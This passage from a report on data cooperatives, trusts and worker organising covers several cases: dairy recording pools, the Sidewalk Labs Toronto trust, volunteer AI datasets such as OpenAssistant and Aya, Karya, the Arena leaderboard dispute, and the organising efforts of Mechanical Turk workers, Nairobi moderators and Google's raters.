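American dairy farmers have pooled data since 1905, when a group in Michigan formed the country's first cow-testing association. Members paid a tester to visit their farms and measure how much milk each cow gave and how much fat was in it. They used the results to decide which cows to breed from and which to sell. Similar associations spread across the country and later merged into larger organisations, and farmers still own many of them.

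The pooled records also show which bulls have productive daughters. One farm has too few cows to tell a good bull from a lucky one, but thousands of farms together can. The US Department of Agriculture was publishing comparisons of bulls by the 1930s, and an industry council took over the national database in 2013. Somewhat under half of American dairy cows are now in the recording system. Farmers outside it can still buy semen from the bulls it identifies, so they free-ride on the others' records.

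The dairy pool has survived this because a farmer who pays for testing learns things about her own cows that she can't learn from anyone else's records. Driver's Seat offered drivers something similar by analysing their own earnings. The nearest equivalent for a doctor would be a record of her accuracy that other buyers accept. The dairy pool also had decades of government help. Taxpayers covered most of the cost of evaluating the country's bulls, whereas Driver's Seat had to persuade public bodies, one at a time, to buy its data.

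Some farm data is also compulsory. Bietti and colleagues describe SAOS, a Scottish farming cooperative whose database tracks livestock through the supply chain until they enter the food chain. The law requires farmers to report most movements of their animals, so SAOS does not have to persuade each of them to contribute.

### A data trust for Toronto

The best-known proposal for a data trust came from Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. In October 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, chose Sidewalk Labs to plan a new neighbourhood beside Lake Ontario. The plans included sensors in streets and buildings, and critics feared constant surveillance. A year later Sidewalk Labs proposed that an independent trust control the data.

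In its 2019 master plan, the company turned this into a non-profit Urban Data Trust with a board of five. Any organisation, including Sidewalk Labs, would need the board's approval to collect or use data from the area's public spaces. The company acknowledged in the plan that the body would not legally be a trust, so its board would not automatically have owed residents a trustee's duties. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, had resigned as an adviser to Sidewalk Labs in October 2018 because the company would not guarantee that others would remove identifying details as they collected data. Other critics asked why a company should design the body that would regulate it.

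Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust in October 2019 and left data governance to Waterfront Toronto and existing law. It abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic. The trust never controlled any data. It would have covered everyone who walked past a sensor, so it would not have needed to recruit anyone. But people who had never chosen the trustees had little reason to trust them, and no elected officials or court backed the arrangement. A developer that set up a trust for its own chatbot users would probably face the same objection.

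### Trust pilots in Britain

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three data trust pilots in early 2019 with government funding. It defined a data trust as a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data. This definition was loose enough to include companies and contracts. One pilot, in the London borough of Greenwich, concerned data from parking spaces and from heating in council housing. Another was about how food businesses could share figures on waste. In the third, conservation groups explored pooling images and sound recordings that could help train software to detect illegal wildlife trade.

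Organisations held most of this data, so the main task was to get them to share it with one another, and individual members had little role. The institute's legal advisers recommended against using trust law, partly because of doubts about whether data can be property. None of the three pilots had a working trust when the institute published its findings in April 2019. That is weak evidence against data trusts, since the pilots lasted only a few months and were meant to find out whether a trust would be useful. The institute later adopted the broader term "data institutions".

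In a 2019 paper, legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed "bottom-up" data trusts, a model closer to trust law. People would pool their legal rights over data and choose among trusts with different aims. The Data Trusts Initiative, which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, began supporting three pilots in 2022. One involved families in a Scottish birth study, another involved residents of the Devon fishing town of Brixham, and the third was the General Practice Data Trust for patients in England.

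The patients' pilot followed public opposition to a plan by the National Health Service in England, announced in 2021, to copy family doctors' records into a central database for research and planning. More than a million people opted out of sharing their data in a single month, and the government postponed the plan indefinitely. Doctors' organisations had also objected, so the opt-outs were not the only pressure. Still, no cooperative or trust described here has come as close to a successful data strike, and the patients needed only a legal right to refuse and a simple way to use it. ChatGPT users can also turn off training on their conversations, but OpenAI does not answer to voters as a government does.

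A patient who opts out because she distrusts one use of her records also refuses many other uses. Trustees could approve the good uses on such patients' behalf. The three pilots produced research and consultation, but none seems to have gone on to manage people's data under a trust deed. Delacroix has continued this line of work at King's College London, where Nicole and colleagues list her as director of the Centre for Data Futures.

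### Free-riders, buyers and start-up money

Free-riding does not explain most of these failures. Drivers gave Driver's Seat data on millions of trips, and thousands of people registered for MIDATA's allergy app. The trusts mostly failed before any individual had to decide whether to join, so they provide no evidence about free-riding. Free-riding is clearer in governance and fees. MIDATA's account holders can leave the voting to members, and Texel's islanders could leave their neighbours to pay the subscriptions.

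A data cooperative may struggle to find buyers because it has too few contributors. Driver's Seat's data might have been worth buying if it had enrolled 5,000 drivers in one city instead of 30. More drivers might have joined if the cooperative had paid real dividends, but it couldn't pay any until someone bought the data. A feedback cooperative could start much smaller. The 500 doctors in the medical order are enough to produce 50,000 comparisons, and a developer can judge the quality of those comparisons without knowing what share of the profession took part.

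Demand should also be less of a problem. AI developers already spend billions of dollars on data work, whereas Driver's Seat had to persuade city governments that they needed its product. But developers can buy from Mercor instead, which has money and a sales force. Members' rules could also leave a cooperative without customers, as Salus's licence would if Salus depended on sales for income.

Almost all of these projects had trouble getting access to data. Driver's Seat depended on connections to drivers' accounts with the companies whose power it wanted to reduce, and the British pilots depended on organisations willing to share their data. A group of raters, however, needs only the answers it will judge, because its members create the judgements themselves.

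Start-up money is likely to be the hardest of these problems for a feedback cooperative. Non-profit status makes a cooperative eligible for grants, but Bietti and colleagues doubt that grants alone can pay for software and marketing. They also found that many data cooperatives had so little money that they took legal advice only when a problem came up. A commercial cooperative can sell shares to outside investors, who may then want control. Equal Care Co-op, an English care provider in Lauer and colleagues' review, deals with this by limiting investors to 10% of the vote. Investors may not accept such a limit from a feedback cooperative when they can invest in an ordinary data vendor instead.

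The published record probably makes this look easier than it is. Lauer and colleagues left out cooperatives they could find only limited information about, and cooperatives that collapsed early are the least likely to have left any. They also found that cooperatives' websites mostly described aims and principles, with few facts about how the organisations worked. Founders and executives wrote the case studies in the report by Nicole and colleagues. Most of the detail on Driver's Seat comes from its funders, one of whom still describes plans to expand to New York by the end of 2023.

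There is also almost no evidence on bargaining. Bietti and colleagues were surprised to find that many European data cooperatives let each member decide about their own data instead of managing a common pool. An organisation run this way can help a member refuse a researcher's request, but it has no joint supply to withhold from a buyer. None of the cooperatives described here is known to have refused to supply a large customer until it paid more.

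A cooperative might need $333,000 before it could bargain over the medical order, because the doctors earn that much over about six weeks. If the developer pays only after accepting the finished data, the cooperative has to borrow the money or ask 500 doctors to wait for their wages, and it loses the whole amount if the developer rejects the work. Mercor has enough capital to pay its contractors while it waits. A new cooperative could ask for weekly instalments, take smaller orders, or begin with people willing to work unpaid.

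## Volunteer and community projects that have collected training data

There is no public record of a data cooperative, data trust or union supplying preference data to an AI developer under a contract. A confidential contract could exist, since vendors rarely publish their contracts, but a cooperative that had won one would have good reason to advertise it.

The closest collective agreement concerns books. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association with more than 15,000 members, helped write the standard contract between authors and Created by Humans, a company that licenses books to AI developers, according to Poets & Writers' *An AI Licensing Platform Takes Off*. The Guild encourages its members to take part, but the partnership is not exclusive and each author decides individually, so the Guild cannot withhold its members' books as a group.

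Five projects have collected data from large numbers of people, and some of that data is very close to human feedback.

| Project | What contributors get | How long people contributed | Who decides how others use the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Points and an open dataset | Most of 2023 | Nobody; the licence lets anyone use it |
| Aya | An open dataset in their languages | About eight months | Nobody; the data is open |
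| Te Hiku Media | Tools that understand Māori | Ten days for the main recording drive | A broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes |
| Karya | Wages and a promised share of resales | Since 2021, with many people doing a little each | Karya and its clients |
| Arena | Free use of leading models | Since 2023 | The company |

Karya and Arena both sell to AI developers, but their contributors do not run them. Te Hiku, which answers to its community, mainly builds its own tools instead of supplying developers.

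### OpenAssistant

OpenAssistant began in early 2023 as an attempt to build a free alternative to ChatGPT from volunteers' work. Volunteers wrote prompts, answered other people's prompts as a chatbot should, and rated or ranked the answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 of these small tasks, an average of about 46 each. The work would have cost $625,000 at a dollar a task, the lowest price Lambert gives for a human comparison.

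The website awarded points for each task and ranked volunteers on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Writing an answer earned more points than writing a prompt, and many of the points depended on how other volunteers judged the answer. Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which showed who had received the most complaints. Volunteers could propose changes to the guidelines for judging answers, which a vendor's contractors rarely get to do.

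Three people ranked each set of answers, and the site merged their rankings with a voting method that accepts the most widely shared preferences first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. If two people rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C, the merged ranking is A, B, C, because all three put C last and two of them prefer A to B.

Contributions to OpenAssistant were very uneven across volunteers and tasks. Kilcher and colleagues write that a small number of "power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, though they give no percentage. Volunteers started 66,497 conversations, but 52,159 of these (78%) never got past the opening prompt. They wrote so many prompts that the site chose among them by lottery. A vendor can pay people to do whatever tasks a client orders, whereas OpenAssistant had only points to steer volunteers towards harder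 tasks.

In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Most of the data was in English and Spanish. Spanish was common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking AI circles had publicised the project. Anyone treating these volunteers' preferences as the public's would first have to correct for who chose to take part.

People seem to have enjoyed contributing. More than 95% of those surveyed were glad they had contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, although 41% found them repetitive. But the survey was posted on the project's chat server, where people who had lost interest were unlikely to see it.

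The rankings also had a technical weakness. Volunteers ranked answers written by other people, not by the model, because the project was already collecting those rankings for quality control. When the team used the rankings for RLHF, the results were mixed. One model's rating in a chatbot comparison rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that RLHF helped less than it had helped OpenAI partly because the ranked answers didn't come from the model. To avoid this problem, a group of volunteers would need to run its own model or get access to a developer's.

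Yannic Kilcher, the founder of OpenAssistant, announced in October 2023 that the project was closing. According to *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023), it closed because other teams had used its dataset and the work of running its infrastructure and moderation was no longer justified. Many contributors had also reportedly drifted away. The project had never relied on volunteer labour alone, since companies including Stability AI and Hugging Face had donated computing.

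OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant* page now describes the project as finished and points to a second, final dataset. In 2026 the European Open Source AI Index still lists its data and code, though some of the links no longer work. The permissive licence lets any company train on the conversations without paying or consulting the people who wrote them. Free reuse was the purpose of the project for volunteers who wanted an open alternative to ChatGPT, but it also left them with nothing to bargain with.

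### Aya

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, organised a similar effort for languages that AI developers had neglected. Fluent speakers wrote new pairs of prompts and answers in their own languages or revised existing ones, and rated each other's work. *Aya Dataset* (2024) reports that 2,997 people from 119 countries produced 204,114 pairs in 65 languages over eight months, an average of 68 pairs each. *Aya Model* (2024) gives the number of countries as 110 and describes the project as a year-long initiative.

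These pairs are examples of how to answer, so they resemble preference data less than OpenAssistant's rankings do. They also stay useful for longer, since a good answer in Yoruba can help train later models as well as current ones.

A chatbot that works badly in someone's language may improve noticeably with a few thousand good examples, which only speakers of that language can write. This gave Aya's contributors a reason to take part that English speakers working for OpenAssistant mostly lacked. But contributing did not guarantee a better model. *Aya Model* left Wolof out of its training, so the pairs that Wolof speakers had written did not improve that model.

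The volunteers' pairs also made up only 0.04% of the 513 million in the larger Aya Collection, which Cohere released in 114 languages. Researchers made most of that collection by reformatting and translating existing datasets. Each pair from a native speaker is probably worth far more than a translated one, but a developer can produce a large amount of material without recruiting anyone.

The Aya collection drive finished before the dataset came out in February 2024. It produced a public dataset and free annotation software, both of which remain usable without the volunteers. Cohere had set a goal that people could reach in months, which suits unpaid work much better than a developer's continuing need for new comparisons. Like OpenAssistant, Cohere gave the contributors' data away, but Cohere was itself a developer and went on to build more models under the Aya name.

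### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media is a charitable Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, founded in 1990 and collectively owned by five iwi, or tribes, according to the public radio broadcaster RNZ (2024). By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how Te Hiku used money from a government fund and worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate transcription.

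To train speech recognition, Te Hiku needed recordings matched to their exact words, so it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022. The recordings provided 310 hours of labelled speech. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that the resulting software transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy and has outperformed big technology companies' attempts.

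Te Hiku needed only a few minutes from each volunteer, in one short drive, because speech recordings remain useful. A phrase read correctly in 2018 can still train new speech recognisers. A comparison of two chatbot answers loses value when the chatbot changes, so a supplier of preference data would need people to keep contributing.

Te Hiku also did not give the data away. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, Te Hiku's account of its own projects, connects control over data with Māori self-determination and *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. A guardian looks after something for others without owning it outright, so the idea resembles a trustee's duty, though it comes from Māori custom rather than English law.

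Under Te Hiku Media's licence for Kaituhi, its transcription tool, organisations that upload recordings remain guardians of those recordings and decide who else in their group may use them. The licence prohibits anyone from using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a technology company could run Māori broadcasts through Kaituhi and train a competing product on the transcripts. These terms may be hard to enforce against a large developer.

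Te Hiku has had to accept conditions too. When it sought old Māori recordings from RNZ, the terms ruled out financial gain from access to the recordings and any use beyond what the parties had agreed. They also provided for a review of Te Hiku's tools, to check whether the tools handled dialects better and transcribed accurately, particularly names that people no longer use. A feedback cooperative could ask for a similar review. The 500 doctors in the medical order, for instance, might make delivery conditional on testing the finished chatbot's answers about strokes.

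Te Hiku has lasted longer than OpenAssistant partly because it already had staff, archives and public funding when it began to collect data. New Zealand's ministry for business and innovation, MBIE, is funding it to develop a tool that combines Māori and English material for climate change research. People who read a few phrases for Te Hiku do not need to attend meetings or pay dues, and their iwi already had ways to make decisions. Raters who know each other only through a website start without staff, archives, public funding or an established way to make decisions.

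### Karya

Karya, an Indian non-profit launched in 2021, pays low-income people to record speech, do transcription and translation, and evaluate AI systems on their phones. It is the only one of these projects that pays wages, has large AI developers as customers and pursues a social mission. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research among the organisations it works with. By January 2026, Karya had signed up 134,565 workers, 58.1% of them women.

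The pay is high by local standards. Karya claimed in its 2024 report to pay 20 times the Indian minimum wage, and an NDTV headline from February 2026 gave the rate as 450 rupees an hour, or roughly $5. But each person gets little work. By July 2026 Karya had paid $4.42 million in wages and signed up more than 200,000 people, an average of at most $22 each since it began, or less than four and a half hours' work at $5 an hour. Some of them will have done no work, so the average for active workers is higher. The annual report profiles one data validator in Assam who had earned $1,500 and two other workers who had earned $464 and $333, but it does not present these sums as typical.

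Karya deliberately spreads its work among many people. *Time* reported in 2023 that workers could earn at most about $1,500 through the app, roughly an average year's income in India, before giving up their place to someone else. Karya told them from the start that the job was temporary. The limit brings some money to many households, but workers who expect to leave have little reason to build an organisation that bargains for them.

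Karya's payments to workers have not grown as fast as its workforce. It paid $1.29 million from January to July 2025, and its published totals suggest that it paid about $1.2 million in the first half of 2026, when it had many more workers.

Karya also promises workers royalties, which are further payments each time it resells a dataset they helped to make. Workers don't have to do any more work to receive them. In practice the royalties have been "thin", according to *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*, an August 2026 opinion article in Policy Circle. Karya's headline figures cover wages and don't include a separate total for royalties.

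One likely reason is that much of its data is free. Nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, a large collection of Indian dialects, and the project is making the recordings open, so nobody has to pay for them again. Royalties on preference data would probably be even smaller, because few buyers want comparisons of outputs from another company's old model.

Some of Karya's newer work provides human feedback on language models' answers. For Samiksha, a project with Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, it collected more than 20,000 real questions from people about subjects such as health and money. It then used experts, paid members of the public and automated scoring to test how well language models answer in eleven Indian languages. Developers still need local people for this kind of work because AI judges are least reliable in languages with little training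 text.

Karya's workers do not control it. Its managers negotiate with clients, and donors pay for training and expansion. Karya and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, have written a code of conduct that covers fair pay, consent and complaints. Karya's workers cannot vote out managers who break the code, as a cooperative's members could, so they have to rely on the managers' commitment to it. But Karya has had the donors, staff and reputation to win contracts with leading developers, which no data cooperative is known to have done.

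### Arena

Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Visitors get free access to leading models each time they use the site, so Arena, unlike OpenAssistant, has never had to rely on goodwill.

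The researchers formed a company in April 2025, and by June 2026 its revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Voters supplied the judgements that made the ranking famous, but voting gave them no shares and no say in the company's policies.

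Those policies became controversial the month the company formed. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million votes on 243 models and argued that Arena favoured a few large developers. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and developers could choose which version to publish. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

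The paper's statistical point is that the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. In its test, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. With a margin that size, the best of ten identical models would score about 16 points too high on average by luck alone. The paper's own simulations suggest larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent, with one passage giving about 100 points from ten versions and another about 50 points from twenty.

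Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the two identical models' margins of error overlapped. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. This is a good answer to the problem of luck, but it does not address the fact that private testing also lets a developer find out which version Arena's voters like best before committing to one.

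The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. Arena pointed out that it had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. But it promised to state the rule on multiple versions explicitly in a future policy, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this point. Arena agreed to mark retired models and to label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every private score, but Arena's announced changes did not include this.

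Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from Arena's contributors and Google 19.2%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that visitors send to that model, so entering more versions brings in more data. When the researchers went from one version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% the paper reported. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models that anyone can download, a total of 38.6%. The disagreement on this point is mostly about which models count as open.

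Arena's prompts are valuable for training. Singh and colleagues trained one model on a mixture with no Arena data and another on a mixture that was 70% Arena data. On a test built from Arena-style prompts, the first model won 23.5% of comparisons and the second won 49.9%. Arena answered that the test has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it does not show that real voters would prefer the second model as strongly. The result still shows that developers can use data from Arena's visitors to improve their models as well as to rank them.

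If Arena's visitors had belonged to a cooperative, they could have voted on how many versions a developer could test, or charged the companies that received most of the prompts. They would find it hard to organise now because most come for free access to models and have no connection with one another. A visitor who stops voting also loses that access but barely affects the ranking. Arena is starting to depend less on their votes, since it now measures factual accuracy and performance on long tasks as well as people's preferences.

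## What data workers have won by organising

Data workers have more reason to organise than Arena's visitors, because many of them depend on the work for their income. They have been organising since at least 2009, with several kinds of results. An employer may recognise an organisation as speaking for its staff, or a labour authority may certify it. An employer may also sign an agreement with the organisation on particular terms, or raise pay without recognising it or signing anything. A court or labour board can order bargaining, reinstatement or compensation.

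| Group | Recognition | Signed agreement | Pay rise | Rulings and awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | None, though Amazon met organisers | None | None | None |
| Content moderators in Nairobi | None known | None known | None known | Courts let them sue Meta in Kenya |
| Google raters at Appen | None | None | From as little as $10 an hour to about $14 | No ruling, but six regained their jobs with back pay |
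| YouTube Music contractors | Unanimous vote in 2023 | None | None | Order to Google to bargain, later set aside |
| Google help writers at Accenture | Certified in 2023 | With Accenture in 2024 | Unclear | Order to Google to bargain, challenged in court |
| TikTok moderators in Berlin | Works council | None known with their union | None known | None known |

### Turkopticon and Dynamo

Customers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, known as requesters, could reject finished work, keep it and pay nothing. In 2009 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, both entering graduate school, released Turkopticon, browser software that let workers read each other's reviews of a requester before accepting a task. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, reports that 20,000 workers a month used it at its peak.

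The reviews helped workers avoid bad requesters, but Amazon did not change the rules that allowed those requesters to operate. The volunteers who maintained the software burned out. One of Turkopticon's makers told the German union IG Metall that most requesters they had spoken to wanted some kind of reputation system, although workers sometimes abused this one. He did not know what Amazon thought of it, but he knew the company had bought the web address turkopticon.com.

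Dynamo, which opened in 2014, was meant to help the same workers act together. Anyone who had completed more than 100 approved tasks could join under a random name, which protected them from retaliation by Amazon or requesters. Members proposed ideas in 140 characters, and an idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favour and more votes for than against. Salehi, Irani and colleagues report in *We Are Dynamo* that 470 workers registered in six months and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns.

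In the larger campaign, workers wrote guidelines for academic researchers who used Mechanical Turk. The guidelines covered fair pay, privacy and respect for workers' online communities, and 171 workers and 45 researchers signed them. A researcher who ignored them faced no penalty beyond a complaint to a university ethics board. In the other campaign, workers wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about their lives and work. Dynamo published 21 of the letters, and newspapers and radio stations covered the campaign.

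Salehi and colleagues found that campaigns tended to fail in two ways. Some stalled when the next step took too much work. The academic guidelines lay half finished for weeks until one worker spent 20 hours completing the draft, the kind of effort Olson expected people to leave to others. Other campaigns ran into quarrels, often when someone who had been silent objected to a decision others thought was settled. Each problem made the other worse, because people who feared an argument stopped contributing.

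Several features of the work made this worse. Some workers stayed only for days or weeks, and a "contract" with a requester might last a few minutes. Workers met only online, in forums with a history of feuds. Many had chosen the work for its independence, and some feared that higher pay would drive requesters away. The researchers kept the campaigns going by setting deadlines, drafting text and calming disputes, so Dynamo depended on a few people who had time to do this.

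Irani reached a similar conclusion about Turkopticon. In 2019 she raised a grant to put workers in charge of it, and only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on important decisions. Their survey the next year found overwhelming opposition to "mass rejections", in which a requester refuses to pay for a whole batch of work, which also lowers workers' approval ratings. If a requester rejected 80 tasks in one day by a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no earlier rejections, her rating would fall from 100% to 92.6%, below the 95% that many requesters demanded. The workers proposed counting only the first ten rejections a day, which would have left her at 99.0%.

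They gathered a few thousand signatures and brought a worker who had lost her access to jobs this way to a meeting with Amazon. According to the organisers, Amazon agreed that the rejections had been unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records. In 2022 a requester refused to pay for 70,000 one-cent tasks. Amazon acknowledged the error but would not compensate the workers for the $700 in unpaid wages or the damage to their ratings.

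The organisers got Amazon to restore accounts that it had suspended by mistake. This helped individual workers, but Amazon did not commit to changing its rules. Irani writes as a founder and fundraiser, so she would probably have mentioned a larger victory if there had been one.

### Moderators and labellers in Nairobi

Sama, the outsourcing firm that labelled violent text for OpenAI, also moderated posts for Facebook. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union to conditions at the firm. Sama had dismissed an earlier organiser, Daniel Motaung, in 2019 after he and his colleagues demanded better pay and conditions. In the dismissal letter, Sama wrote that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk.

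The May 2023 vote to form the union did not oblige any company to negotiate. Kenyan law requires an employer to recognise a union that has signed up a majority of the staff it could represent. The voters came from several firms, and many had already lost their jobs, so reaching a majority at any one employer was difficult.

The moderators have made more progress in court. Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. In early 2023 Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and cut about 260 jobs, and Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. More than 180 moderators then sued all three companies, claiming that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them. In June a judge provisionally treated Meta as their main employer, barred the companies from ending their contracts while the case continued, and ordered psychological care for them. Settlement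 talks failed in October.

Meta argued that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. It also said it required its contractors to provide counselling and pay above local rates. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that both cases could go ahead. Neither case is known to have produced a final award of damages.

Even a limited success in court can encourage a company to leave. By 2025 a contractor was moderating content for Meta in Ghana, where lawyers were preparing similar claims. Kenya's government has also worried about losing the work. In December 2024 President William Ruto supported changing the law to protect companies from such lawsuits when they outsource work to Kenya.

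Kenyan labellers have since formed a separate Data Labelers Association, co-founded by Joan Kinyua and launched at a policy roundtable, according to SUPERRR's *Data Work*. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh secrecy agreements (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day describing pornography frame by frame for an AI data company, then work a second job writing messages as the personas of AI sex bots. The association held one of its largest events in February 2026 to recruit members, but it is not known to have a bargaining agreement with any employer.

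### Google's raters and their employers

Google's raters judge search results, advertisements and chatbot answers, which is very similar to producing preference data. Contractors employ most of them, and thousands worked for RaterLabs, a subsidiary of the Australian company Appen. Raters organised through the Alphabet Workers Union, which accepts Google employees and contractors' staff and is part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

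In late 2022, some Google raters met Appen's chief executive. Raters then got their first raise. CODE-CWA's *Google Raters Participated in Historic Action at Google HQ* reports that pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14, while a union member told Computer Weekly that the new rate was $14.50. The union estimated that the raise was worth more than $10 million a year, or about $2,000 for each of the roughly 5,000 raters it was campaigning for. A $4 raise over a full year of 29-hour weeks would come to $6,032, so most raters probably worked fewer hours or had already earned more than $10 an hour. Neither Google nor Appen answered Computer Weekly's questions, and rising prices may also have influenced the decision to raise pay.

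The raise still left raters below the $15 minimum that Google had announced for its contractors' staff. They also could not work more than 29 hours a week, so they did not qualify for health insurance or sick leave. In an NPR report carried by KQED, Google said that its suppliers managed all the raters' employment terms.

In May 2023 one of the raters, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to two senators that raters often had too little time to check long chatbot answers and that this could make the product more dangerous. Two weeks later Appen dismissed him and five other raters who had been organising. The union filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces American labour law, and Appen reinstated all six with back pay, according to CWA's *Organizing Update*. This happened quickly, but without a ruling that would have helped other workers.

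In January 2024 Google told Appen it was ending their contract, which had earned Appen $82.8 million in 2023. The work stopped in March, less than 15 months after the raise took effect. Google said it was making its supplier arrangements more efficient, and there is no direct evidence that the union influenced its decision.

Another contractor, GlobalLogic, employed raters for Google's newer AI products. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 the union accused GlobalLogic of stopping staff from discussing their pay and firing one of them for starting such conversations. The union put the number of raters at about 1,800. By May, The Nation (2025) put it at about 1,400 and reported hundreds of layoffs that year. Raters supplied by staffing agencies earned about two thirds of what their colleagues did after the agencies took their cut.

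*Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had dismissed over 200 more people and that, according to internal documents, it was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. If it worked, the system could replace the raters, who were trying to organise at the time. Google again said that the contractors were responsible for working conditions.

### Can contractors' staff bargain with Google?

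A union that bargains only with a Google contractor may ask for more than the contractor can afford without Google's agreement. The Alphabet Workers Union has therefore tried to establish that Google is a joint employer of its contractors' workers. Its two main cases show what raters could expect, although they involve other workers.

The first group was a Cognizant team in Texas that worked on YouTube Music's content. They voted 41 to 0 to join the union in April 2023. Google refused to bargain because an American employer must refuse before it can challenge a union election in court, as Insurance Journal's *Google Must Bargain With YouTube Worker Union, US Labor Board Rules* (2024) explains. In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board ordered Google to bargain. Eight weeks later, some of the team were speaking to Austin's city council when a colleague interrupted to say they had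 all lost their jobs, Fortune (2024) reported. The union alleged retaliation, while Google said its contract with Cognizant had expired as scheduled. In January 2025 a federal appeals court set the bargaining order aside because the contract was over.

The second group worked for Accenture, writing Google's help pages. Around the time of their union vote in 2023, the companies decided to cut most of the team's jobs and send work overseas. A trainer on the team told Fortune (2023) that the replacements would be rushed through training and quality would suffer. The writers nevertheless won certification that November and a first contract in December 2024. CWA's *Alphabet Workers Applaud NLRB's Decision to Hold Google Accountable* calls this a contract "with a Google office", but Accenture negotiated it as the employer, and Google refused to take part.

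On 8 April 2026 the NLRB ruled that this refusal was illegal and ordered Google to bargain. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, Google replied that it did not object to the writers' union but did not control the writers' employment. Google also argued that it no longer set the pay or benefit standards for Accenture's staff that had been an important reason for treating it as an employer. The board refused to consider this argument because Google had raised it too late.

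Google's argument gives cautious buyers a reason to drop minimum standards for their contractors' staff, because setting them may create a duty to bargain with those workers. That would hurt contributors, since the $15 minimum had been one of the raters' best arguments for a raise. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026) argues that Google is an employer because it has full control over the work, so labelling instructions could also create a duty to bargain. Developers would find it harder to stop telling raters how to judge an answer than to stop setting wages.

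Google and the union both asked federal appeals courts in different parts of the country to review the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). The choice of court may decide the result. The board now has a Republican majority and may reconsider other precedents that favour unions, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

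### A survey of American data workers

AWU-CWA also worked with TechEquity, an advocacy group, on one of the few studies of data workers in the United States. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 people with 15 long interviews. Both organisations had an interest in the findings, since TechEquity does advocacy and the union was campaigning to organise these workers. There is no register of American data workers from which to draw a random sample. People who answer such a survey may also be unhappier than those who don't, so the percentages describe the respondents better than they describe the workforce.

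The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer. The 29-hour week matches the limit on Appen's raters, which suggests many respondents had similar contracts.

Hourly rates also leave out time spent waiting for tasks. About two thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week and 26% waited more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for it. Someone who earned $435 for 29 hours and waited another eight without pay would really make $11.76 an hour. This problem does not depend much on the sample, because any contractor paid by the task earns nothing when tasks run out.

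In the same survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks without adequate training.

### Works councils and strikes in Germany and Spain

German employees can elect a works council without a union first winning recognition. The employer must consult the council about many decisions and needs its agreement on some, including the use of software that monitors staff. A council of raters could therefore negotiate over a system that scored their accuracy or timed their answers, though wages are mainly a matter for unions.

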